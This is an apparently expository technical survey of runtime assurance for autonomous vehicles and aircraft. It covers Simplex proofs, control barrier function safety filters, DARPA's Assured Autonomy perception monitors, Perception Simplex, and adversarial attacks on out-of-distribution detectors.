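ModelPlex starts with a proof about one vehicle. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues prove a general rule for Simplex designs that engineers can apply to many vehicles, even when the advanced controller is a black box. They work in the PVS proof assistant with Plaidypvs, a NASA library that adds differential dynamic logic to PVS.

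The rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three smaller proofs. They use a handover condition, which the engineers choose and which describes states from which the fallback can cope:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor permits the advanced controller or the handover condition holds.
2. Whenever the advanced controller runs between checks, the vehicle stays safe, and if the monitor then withdraws permission, the handover condition holds.
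3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the vehicle safe for as long as it runs.

The researchers applied the rule to a vehicle that starts at rest and must stop before a wall a distance L away. It can accelerate or brake at up to A. They could complete the proof only after limiting the time between checks to √(L/A), a requirement that a simulation with frequent checks might never have revealed. A vehicle that accelerates fully for that long covers half of L and needs the other half to stop. With L = 50 metres and A = 5 m/s², the limit is about 3.2 seconds.

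In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues add a rule for returning control to the advanced controller and apply the framework to models of three drone operations: following another drone, sidestepping oncoming traffic, and staying inside a circular airspace. For the sidestep, the time between checks must be shorter than the time the drone takes to move sideways by the required separation. A further rule establishes only that the advanced controller regains control in at least one possible run, so a drone could satisfy it and still spend an entire flight under the fallback.

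Some of the thresholds printed in the two papers appear to be wrong. The position threshold in the wall example subtracts a time from a speed. The formula for following another drone permits a smaller gap when the monitor checks less often, although it should require a larger one. Engineers should rederive both thresholds before using them in a vehicle.

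## Correcting commands instead of switching: control barrier functions

Switching to a backup controller discards the advanced controller's command entirely. If a drone's planned turn is slightly too tight, a Simplex system may make the drone stop and hover, even though a slightly wider turn would have been safe. A **safety filter** instead passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

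The filter performs the functions of the monitor and the switch and most of those of the fallback, so engineers have to verify all of it. Its calculation is also harder than a Simplex monitor's, because it has to determine which commands are safe at each moment rather than only whether the advanced controller may stay in control. Control barrier functions are a widely used way to do this.

### The barrier condition

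A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state of the vehicle. The number is positive in the states that the designers want to protect, zero at their edge and negative outside. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. In other words, h may fall no faster than αh. Far from danger h is large and may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as the vehicle nears the edge, and at the edge it is zero. If h starts positive and always obeys the condition, it never becomes negative. The theory also allows other functions of h in place of αh, but *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that engineers often use the linear one in practice.

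A valid h must leave at least one permitted command in every protected state, so those states must be recoverable as well as safe. The distance d to an obstacle fails this test because it is positive even when the vehicle is too close to stop. Validity can depend on a single term. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, show that a valid function for an inverted pendulum becomes invalid without the term that multiplies the angle by the rotation speed.

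For the vehicle approaching the parked lorry, let u be the braking command in m/s², and leave out the 0.3-second delay to keep the arithmetic short. A suitable function is the distance that would remain after full braking at b = 5 m/s²:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Its rate of change is −v + vu/b, so the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v)

At 70 metres and 20 m/s, h is 70 − 40 = 30. With α = 0.5, the vehicle must brake at 5 × (1 − 15/20) = 1.25 m/s² or more. If the advanced controller commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged, but if it commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 1.25 m/s² instead.

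The filter chooses the u that minimises (u − requested u)² while satisfying the barrier condition and the limits of the brakes and engine. With one command, it simply takes the larger of two numbers. A vehicle that can also steer has many permitted combinations of braking and steering, so the filter has to search for the one nearest to the request. This search is usually a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

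The constant α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 0.5, the filter starts to slow a vehicle travelling at a steady 20 m/s when the lorry is 80 metres away. With α = 2, it starts at 50 metres and then has to brake harder. A switch with no delay would brake fully at 40 metres, so raising α makes the filter behave more like a switch.

### Allowing for disturbances

Now suppose a disturbance can cancel up to W = 1 m/s² of the braking, as the wet patch of road did earlier. The filter must satisfy the barrier condition for every disturbance within this bound, and for the braking vehicle, checking the worst one is enough.

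Keeping the same h and requiring 1 m/s² more braking, which gives u ≥ W + b(1 − αh/v), doesn't work. At the edge, where h = 0, the vehicle would have to brake at 6 m/s², but its brakes can deliver only 5. This happens because, under the old h, a vehicle 40 metres away at 20 m/s counts as safe, although in the worst case it needs 50 metres to stop.

The disturbance therefore has to go into h as well:

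h = d − v²/(2(b − W))

u ≥ W + (b − W)(1 − αh/v)

At 70 metres and 20 m/s, h is now 20, and the vehicle must brake at 1 + 4 × (1 − 10/20) = 3 m/s² or more. At the edge, where h = 0, the filter requires exactly 5 m/s², which the brakes can provide. The table compares the minimum braking each filter requires at 20 m/s.

| Distance to lorry | No disturbance | Old h, tightened condition | New h, using b − W |
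|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 70 m | 1.25 m/s² | 2.25 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 50 m | 3.75 m/s² | 4.75 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² (impossible) | Outside the protected set |

The filter in the third column is dangerous because its fault appears late. At 50 metres it accepts braking at 4.75 m/s², which looks reasonable, but in the worst case only full braking would stop the vehicle in time. By the time the filter has no permitted commands left, the vehicle may already be certain to hit the lorry.

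Sensor errors need similar treatment. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of the barrier function for choosing safe commands when measurements are uncertain. Suppose the braking vehicle measures a distance of 70 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, but the distance may be wrong by 2 metres and the speed by 0.5 m/s. The worst state that fits these readings is 68 metres at 20.5 m/s, so the filter has to command braking at 3.5 m/s² instead of 3. The paper also uses the barrier function to calculate how much error a learned perception system may make, and tests the method on a simulated Segway. If an enemy falsified the distance by 20 metres, the error would far exceed such a limit, and the vehicle would need some other way to detect the deception.

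### When the disturbance exceeds the bound

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s is at the edge of the new protected set when it is 50 metres from the lorry. If the disturbance is 2 m/s² instead of 1, the guarantee no longer applies. Full braking slows the vehicle at only 3 m/s², so it hits the lorry at 10 m/s.

**Input-to-state safety** is a guarantee that weakens gradually instead. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) introduced barrier functions for this purpose, and *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives a formal definition. If the disturbance never exceeds δ, the vehicle stays in the larger set where

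h + γ(δ) ≥ 0

The function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with δ. Designers can use it to determine how far the vehicle may stray outside the original set.

For example, take the original filter, with no allowance for disturbances, and assume that the speed never exceeds 20 m/s. A disturbance of δ reduces dh/dt by at most 20δ/5 = 4δ. With α = 0.5, h therefore cannot fall below −8δ, because at that point the filter requires enough extra braking to cancel the disturbance. This limit is 8 metres below zero for a disturbance of 1 m/s² and 16 metres below zero for 2 m/s². To allow for disturbances of up to 1 m/s², the designers could make the vehicle stop for an imaginary obstacle 8 metres in front of the lorry. However, the filter requires braking of more than 5 m/s² when h is negative, so the guarantee holds only if the brakes can supply it.

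Alan and colleagues tested the idea on an automated heavy lorry, driven without its trailer, that had to keep a safe distance from a vehicle in front. Their first filter worked in simulation, but the real lorry's braking system did not respond as the model predicted, and they report a safety violation and a collision. They measured the discrepancy and added a term to the filter to limit its effect. In a repeat test, the lorry braked earlier and harder and kept a safe distance. Alan and colleagues describe this as a cycle of design, testing and redesign. The cycle suits a fault in the lorry's own brakes because engineers can measure it, but they cannot measure an enemy's worst attack in advance.

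*Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) prefers the name "disturbance-to-state safety", since the input is a disturbance and not a command. It traces such designs back to 2006, including one for disturbances with an unknown bound. Designers using that design do not have to choose W, but they cannot say in advance how far the vehicle might stray. Other designs tolerate disturbances only up to a definite limit. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) says that a large enough disturbance violates its condition, after which safety "may no longer be guaranteed".

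### Choosing a bound for an enemy

A robust filter satisfies its condition for every disturbance within W, however unlikely. The guarantee therefore holds even against an attacker who understands the filter perfectly and pushes at the worst possible moment, as long as the push stays within W. A guarantee based on how often disturbances occur would be much weaker against an attacker, who does not choose them at random. The protection a robust filter provides still depends on how the designers arrived at W.

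Suppose the vehicle is following a car. The designers might observe that drivers seldom brake harder than 4 m/s² and use that as the bound, but a hostile driver can exceed it by pressing the pedal harder. A bound based on tyre grip, perhaps 10 m/s² on a dry road, is firmer because no driver can exceed it by braking. However, a driver willing to hit a bridge support will stop much faster. A weather forecast may bound the wind on a drone but not the downwash from a hostile aircraft overhead. To bound the downwash, the designers would need to know the other aircraft's maximum thrust and how close it can get.

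Physical bounds are usually larger than bounds based on normal behaviour, and can require much larger safety margins. If the disturbance could cancel 3 m/s² of the braking, the vehicle would need 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s, twice as far as with W = 1.

### Barrier-based Simplex

Designers can also use a barrier function to decide when to switch to the fallback, without correcting any commands. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that predicts h at the end of the next control period from its current value and rates of change. The monitor subtracts the largest possible prediction error and switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches near the limits of the region where the error calculation applies. This requires much less computation than reachability analysis, because the monitor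 only evaluates polynomials derived beforehand.

The method was tested on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, which had to keep the voltage from a solar installation within 3% of 480 volts. To measure how early the monitor acted, the test used a controller that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would otherwise have broken the limit at 130.2 steps.

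The advanced controller was a neural network. Damare and colleagues attacked it by searching for states in which it would issue an unrecoverable command even though it behaved safely in very similar states. Starting from 100,000 states for each attack, they found 8, 6 and 5 such states in three versions of the network's surroundings. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the neural network ran alone, and none did when the monitor could switch to the fallback. But the monitor received correct measurements throughout, so the experiment does not test whether an attacker could deceive it. Damare and colleagues left noise and uncertain dynamics to future work.

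### A filter on a real F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their filter, Guardrails, flew on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the U.S. Air Force modified to test control software.

Guardrails avoids the need for a formula for h. It simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state, and takes h to be the smallest safety margin along the way. It also avoids the optimisation. The command is a blend:

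command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when h is large and rises to 1 as h falls to 0. A strict reading of ASTM F3269's rule against mixing commands might prohibit this blending. The proof allows it because the fallback has full control at the edge of the recoverable set, where it can still save the aircraft.

In September 2024 the team completed 14 tests in five flights, and in many of them the pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between the floor of 18,700 feet and the ceiling of 22,700 feet and did not cross the geofence. In one test the pilot kept trying to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds, while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it.

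Guardrails enforced the g-force limit less exactly. It never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured force sometimes exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls overshot in a way the simplified model did not predict. The researchers suggest a larger margin or a better model. The aircraft also bounced gently when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits. Giving the fallback more authority would reduce the bouncing, but the researchers had decided to leave the pilot as much control as possible.

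These tests are good evidence that a filter can withstand a hostile advanced controller. They are much weaker evidence that it can handle adverse conditions around the aircraft, because the model Guardrails used to predict the aircraft's path ignored wind.

### Ground collision avoidance with barrier functions

*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) applies a filter to ground collisions, the hazard that Auto GCAS addresses. Auto GCAS predicts a recovery path, while the filter uses only the aircraft's current state and the terrain around it, so it requires less computation.

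Let h be the aircraft's height above a 100-metre buffer over the ground. The pilot's pitch command does not change h directly, or even the rate at which h changes. It changes the vertical acceleration, so the barrier condition has to include that:

d²h/dt² + k₂(dh/dt) + k₁h ≥ 0

The filter changes the pilot's pitch command as little as possible to satisfy this condition. The researchers set k₁ = k₂²/4, which lets the aircraft approach the buffer as quickly as possible without bouncing. They then used optimisation to choose values for different speeds, pitch angles and bank angles, so that recoveries would start late and be forceful. A second filter reduces the pitch command if it would stall the aircraft or exceed the g limit.

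In 850 simulated dives over flat ground, the aircraft avoided the ground in 849. In the one failure, it started at 1,121 metres in a 65-degree dive at 330 m/s, banked at 97 degrees, and hit the ground despite a 9-g pull lasting about six seconds. The simplified pull-up formula from the section on Auto GCAS gives a height loss of about 770 metres for levelling out at 9 g, even if the pull begins instantly with the wings level. That leaves 350 metres, or just over one second of the dive, to roll upright and build up to 9 g. Probably no filter could have saved the aircraft from that starting state.

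The success rate may not hold over mountains. In separate tests over artificial hills, the filter examined the ground only 750 metres ahead, a distance that an aircraft flying at 300 m/s covers in 2.5 seconds. Altunkaya and Özkol acknowledge that the design needs further testing over real terrain.

### When no command is permitted

The failed dive is an example of **infeasibility**, in which no available command satisfies the barrier condition. The height above the buffer has the same weakness as the distance to the lorry, because it does not reflect whether the aircraft can still pull up. The second filter can also reduce the pull that the first filter requires. Even if each filter is proved safe separately, there may be no single command that satisfies both.

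One answer is to build the vehicle's limits into h, as the braking example does with b − W. Guardrails achieves something similar by simulating a fallback that obeys the aircraft's limits. A third answer is to calculate in advance where the filter will always have a permitted command, which Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* for vehicles with linear equations of motion and flat safety boundaries. They also identify conflicts that no choice of constants such as α can remove. Engineers can therefore discover a conflict before the flight, but linear equations describe an aircraft well only near one flight condition, not throughout a 65-degree dive.

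Robust filters also tend to be conservative. If the braking filter allows for W = 1, it starts slowing a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s at 100 metres instead of 80, even on a dry road. On the F-16, Guardrails intervened relatively far above the altitude floor, and Singletary and colleagues suggest better fallback manoeuvres or a different blend. Alan and colleagues let the protected set grow by a limited amount under disturbance, instead of holding it fixed against the worst case. This is a reasonable trade-off when large disturbances are rare. But an enemy will try to use the whole allowance every time, so designers have to treat the enlarged set as the one the vehicle will actually occupy.

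Another possibility is to estimate W during operation and relax the filter when conditions are calm. This is riskier against an enemy than against weather, because an enemy can wait for the filter to relax before acting. With W lowered to zero, the filter treats a vehicle 40 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s as protected. If an enemy then cancels 1 m/s² of the braking, the vehicle hits the lorry at about 9 m/s. Raising W at that point is too late, because h computed with the higher W is already −10. A safer rule is to let measurements raise W but never lower it below what the enemy could physically do.

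## Monitoring learned perception: DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

The braking filter in the previous section could allow for distance errors of up to 2 metres. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, engineers cannot easily guarantee that it will stay within that limit, because the error depends on what is in the image.

Perception is harder to monitor than control. A monitor can check a braking command by putting the distance and speed into a formula. No comparable formula can determine whether a grid of pixels shows a lorry 70 metres away, so engineers train a network to do it. The monitor also has no true distance to compare with the network's answer, since a vehicle that already had the true distance would not need the network. Collins Aerospace, in its slides on runtime assurance, also questions whether a monitor and backup would be any easier to verify than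 the network they protect.

A monitor can avoid this problem by measuring the same quantity with a different sensor. Or it can check for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike those the network learned from, and treat the network's outputs for them as suspect. DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, funded work on both methods in its Assured Autonomy programme.

### The programme

Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme in its early years, set out a four-year, three-phase plan for 2018 to 2022 in *Assured Autonomy* (2017). William Martin was the project lead by May 2022, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a notice from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

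The central idea was "continual assurance". Before a vehicle enters service, engineers normally argue that it is safe and assume that it will not change afterwards. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the programme's goal as a provisional safety argument, which monitors would keep checking and updating during operation. For example, if tests show that a network is accurate in daylight, the vehicle has to keep checking that it is in daylight for that evidence to apply.

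DARPA divided the research into design tools, runtime monitoring and control, and "dynamic assurance", meaning safety arguments that a computer could re-evaluate as conditions changed. A fourth technical area supplied test vehicles. Neema's illustrative targets included cutting the monitors' computing load from 50% to 10% of the system's normal use, and reducing the number of physical trials, usually 10,000 to 100,000, by a factor of 1,000.

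His stated goal was to guarantee safety "in adversarial environments". That phrase does not appear on DARPA's programme page, and most of the experiments below concern shadows, rain and poor training rather than an adversary.

| Test platform | Team that ran the tests | Research teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on the ground | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Follow the runway centreline and avoid obstacles |
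| Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle | U.S. Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect structures on the seabed without a map |

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports early successes with a land vehicle, an undersea vehicle and an aircraft. HRL's monitor measured how far the land vehicle's behaviour departed from a mathematical model, much as ModelPlex does. The undersea vehicle combined what would normally have been several missions into one. The aircraft work has the most detailed published results.

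### How Boeing's taxiing network failed

Boeing's experimental system, TaxiNet, has a camera on the aircraft's right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions in which the taxiing system would fail. They simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it, and then had to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

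To find the faulty component, the researchers repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft succeeded every time, so the estimates had caused the failures.

Unsurprisingly, the network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and the aircraft veered off where another runway crossed its own and interrupted the painted markings. But the network also did badly between 2 and 3 p.m. under a clear sky, when the images were bright and sharp but the aircraft's shadow was moving across them. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. A monitor that checked only for dark or blurred images would not have flagged the afternoon images.

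Retraining on more varied images helped a great deal. The best version succeeded in 83% of runs and left the runway in only 0.6%, though it still failed at the intersection. Engineers can fix the failures they find this way, but they need a monitor for any they missed.

### Monitoring the network with other sensors

Collins Aerospace built a runtime assurance system around Boeing's taxiing network. To simulate a defect, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained it on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and in another test trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Four monitors watched over it:

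| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's measured velocity to estimate its distance from the centreline | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best recent estimate | When GPS and computer vision are both unavailable |
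| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft recover after a temporary slowdown or stop |

The order of preference reflects how errors build up. An error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity puts the estimated position off by 1.5 metres after 30 seconds. An error of only 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts the inertial estimate off by the same amount after 17 seconds, because the position error grows with the square of the time. The computer vision monitor takes a new measurement of the distance from the line each time, so the system also uses it to correct the GPS estimate.

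The fallback can order the aircraft to slow down or halt, depending on where the monitor predicts it would come to rest. Suppose the aircraft is heading 3 degrees away from the centreline at 10 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It will travel 25 metres before stopping and drift 1.3 metres sideways. At 5 m/s it would drift only 0.3 metres. Slowing down therefore makes it easier to keep the aircraft on the runway and gives the network time to improve its estimate. It also avoids needless stops on the runway, which are hazardous.

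In the runs Collins presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe despite the badly trained network. These are individual demonstrations, so they give no failure rate to compare with Fremont and colleagues' 9.1%. DARPA also reports tests on a small real aircraft. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

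The demonstration worked because other instruments could measure what the network was estimating. Engineers can survey a runway beforehand, and GPS can then locate the aircraft on it. But the survey won't show a fuel truck that has since broken down there. The system also depends on genuine GPS signals, and if the computer vision monitor shares the network's camera, mud on the lens will disable both.

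### Detecting unfamiliar images

Vanderbilt's detector estimates how unusual an image is compared with the training data, and raises an alarm if the images stay unusual. It doesn't need a second source to check the perception system's answer against. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) describe two versions in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, one of which uses a variational autoencoder.

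An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. After training on ordinary images, it usually reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The strangeness score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction.

**Comparing with calibration data.** Engineers can interpret a score of 400 only by comparing it with other scores, so they set aside some ordinary images that the autoencoder did not learn from and calculate their scores in advance. The p-value of a new image is the fraction of these calibration images that score at least as high. If 20 out of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.02. This method is called conformal anomaly detection.

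If the detector raised an alarm whenever the p-value fell below 0.01, about one ordinary image in a hundred would set it off. At 20 images a second, that is a false alarm about every five seconds.

**Combining p-values.** The variational autoencoder produces several slightly different reconstructions of each image, and each reconstruction has its own p-value. The detector combines them into a single number:

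M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1) × εp₂^(ε−1) × … × εp_N^(ε−1)) dε

This works like a series of bets that the image is strange. With ε = ½, each p-value multiplies the stake by 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for ordinary images, the bet breaks even on average. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row would multiply the stake by almost ten million. The integral averages over all values of ε, so engineers do not have to choose one.

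**Accumulating over frames.** The detector then keeps a running total, as Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, sets out:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + M_(t−1) − δ)

Subtracting the constant δ for each image brings the total back towards zero while the images are ordinary, and an alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold τ. Suppose that δ is 6 and τ is 20. A single image with M = 15 raises the total from 0 to only 9, but three in a row raise it to 27 and trigger the alarm, after about 0.15 seconds at 20 images a second.

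The other version of the detector trains a network to map ordinary images close to a central point, and uses an image's distance from that point as its strangeness score. It is faster because it needs only one score per image. It then combines the p-values from a short window of recent images.

#### Detection delay and false alarms

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detector in a driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a network estimated the distance from camera images. The network was trained on scenes with rain settings from 0 to 20 out of 100. Heavier rain could distort its estimates enough to cause a collision, although the simulated rain affected only the images, not the tyres' grip.

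The detector raised the alarm in less than a second, with very few false alarms. But at 100 km/h the car covers 28 metres in a second, so the trigger threshold has to allow for the distance the car travels before the alarm, as it does for the delay before the brakes take hold.

A test on Boeing's airport photographs was less encouraging. The detector learned from 23,403 images of aeroplanes and ground vehicles, with another 5,841 for calibration, and then had to recognise people as something new. Koutsoukos reports an area under the curve of about 0.85, which means the detector would rate a random image of a person as stranger than a random image of a familiar object about 85% of the time. Because the photographs were separate, the detector could not improve its result by accumulating evidence over successive frames.

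Autoencoders reproduce fine detail poorly even in familiar images, which is part of the difficulty. Koutsoukos proposes giving more weight to errors in the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. This should reduce alarms about irrelevant details, such as the texture of the grass beside a runway.

#### What the statistical guarantee assumes

Conformal anomaly detection guarantees that, if the alarm threshold is a p-value of 0.01, no more than about 1% of ordinary images will trigger an alarm. The guarantee requires the new images to be exchangeable with the training and calibration images, which means that shuffling them all together would not change the probability of the sequence. If engineers collected all their calibration images in the morning, the guarantee does not cover images taken in the afternoon.

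Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because each looks almost the same as the last. One slightly unusual frame is usually followed by many more, so a detector that treated them as separate evidence would soon raise a false alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos use several reconstructions of one frame partly to avoid this, and treat the resulting p-values as independent. That assumption seems doubtful, because the reconstructions all come from the same image, and if it is slightly unusual, their p-values will probably all be low. The 1% guarantee does not apply to the complete detector, whose false alarm rate depends on how well engineers tune δ and τ on test data.

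The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not how many unfamiliar images the detector misses. Moreover, a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. It may cope well with a strange-looking cloud, for example, while TaxiNet sometimes failed even at favourable times of day and positions on the runway. An enemy can exploit this by looking for an image that produces a wrong answer without appearing strange.

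### What came of the programme

The programme's most visible products are software tools. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal offers Vanderbilt's design toolchain; Copilot, a language for generating real-time monitors; and AdvoCATE, which helps engineers write and manage safety arguments. NASA's *TC4 ARC Accomplishments* describes further work on AdvoCATE, including an extension for safety arguments that change during operation. This extension is close to DARPA's original idea of continual assurance.

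Collins and Boeing next worked on airborne collision avoidance. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each generated a route around another aircraft. The runtime assurance system predicted the paths of both aircraft and chose between the plans. The tests included a deliberately defective network and a moving storm. Separately, a verification tool found that Boeing's network did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Cofer considers perception the hardest use of neural networks to verify, because vision networks are huge and their requirements are hard to state.

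Boeing also continued to work on taxiing. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports demonstrations on a Cessna Caravan in a joint project with the European regulator, which wanted to establish requirements for safety-related AI. DARPA moved on to the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, which combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning.

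DARPA does not appear to have published a final comparison with Neema's targets. The clearest transfers were to other research projects rather than to military vehicles in service. The underlying problem is also unsolved. Zheng and colleagues recommend in their 2026 research agenda that perception components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful answer as fact.

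### Combining verified and learned perception

Another approach is to give the vehicle a simple perception system that engineers can verify. Perception Simplex, which grew out of Sha's work on the original Simplex, does this for obstacles. It uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups the measured points into objects. Its developers proved that the algorithm will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

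y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. For illustration, let k be 0.01 and b be 0.2 metres. The vehicle is then certain to detect an obstacle 1 metre tall from 80 metres away, but one half as tall only from 30 metres. With brakes that deliver 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, it could stop for the taller obstacle from just under 27 m/s, and for the shorter one from just under 16 m/s. The height of the smallest dangerous obstacle therefore determines the vehicle's safe speed.

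The verified system determines only that an obstacle exists, not what it is or which lane it is in. Perception Simplex therefore brakes to a halt for obstacles that the vehicle would have passed safely. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, reduce this excess caution by letting information flow both ways between the learned and verified systems:

- The learned system tells the verified one where the lanes are. The vehicle still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.
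- The verified system tells the learned one about any obstacle it has missed and lets it propose a new plan. If the new plan is also unsafe, the vehicle brakes.

Safety engineers normally forbid a verified component to rely on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues prove that this reliance is acceptable here as long as lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. If the learned system misses an obstacle but finds the lanes correctly, the vehicle is as safe as under Perception Simplex.

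Synergistic Simplex can be less safe than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 10% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the verified system half the time. When both errors occur, the chance of an accident is 91% with no protection, 10% with Perception Simplex and about 50% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal. That is fair only if the two errors rarely coincide, but glare or a dirty lens could cause both at once because both functions use the same sensor data.

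They tested the lane information in a driving simulator, running each arrangement ten times. To imitate the learned system missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| System | Obstacle in the vehicle's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
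| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both protected systems prevented every collision, and the lane information let the vehicle finish far more often when the obstacle was not in its way. The driving network could not accept instructions from the verified system, so Bansal and colleagues tested such instructions separately with a different planner. In 29 of 39 runs, the vehicle steered round the obstacle and completed its route instead of stopping.

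The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues leave open how to protect a vehicle from an obstacle that crosses its path or is trying to hit it.

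## Testing perception monitors against deliberate manipulation

An out-of-distribution detector is useful when whatever misleads the network also makes the image look unusual, as heavy rain did in Vanderbilt's driving simulator. But an attacker can search for an image that makes the network report an empty road and still gets a normal score from the detector. A detector that misses one dangerous image in a million is excellent if images arrive by chance, but not if an attacker can find one it misses and present it at will.

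*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors that relied on deliberately altered images having some telltale property, and bypassed all of them.

### The two errors an attacker may want

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, distinguish two attacks on a detector. In one, the attacker alters an unfamiliar image so that the detector accepts it. For example, if a car slows down whenever its monitor flags fog, an attacker could make a foggy image look ordinary to the monitor so that the car keeps its speed.

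In the other attack, the attacker alters a harmless image so that the detector rejects it. The fallback then takes over even though the perception network may still be right about the road, and an opponent may be waiting for that to happen. Simply dazzling the camera may also be enough to trigger the fallback.

Moving the alarm threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so researchers often use the area under the curve from the previous section, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Random guessing scores 50%, and a score near zero means the attacker has reversed the detector's ranking.

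### Detecting an altered image is about as hard as classifying it

Collins Aerospace questioned whether a monitor would be any easier to verify than the network it protects. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a related result for images that an attacker has altered slightly.

Let ε be the largest change the attacker can make, by any chosen measure of distance. Tramèr's detector either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε of x.

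Given such a detector, we can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2. Suppose that it receives an altered image at most ε/2 from x:

1. If the detector labels the altered image, the classifier uses that label.
2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches every image within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector labels, and uses that label.

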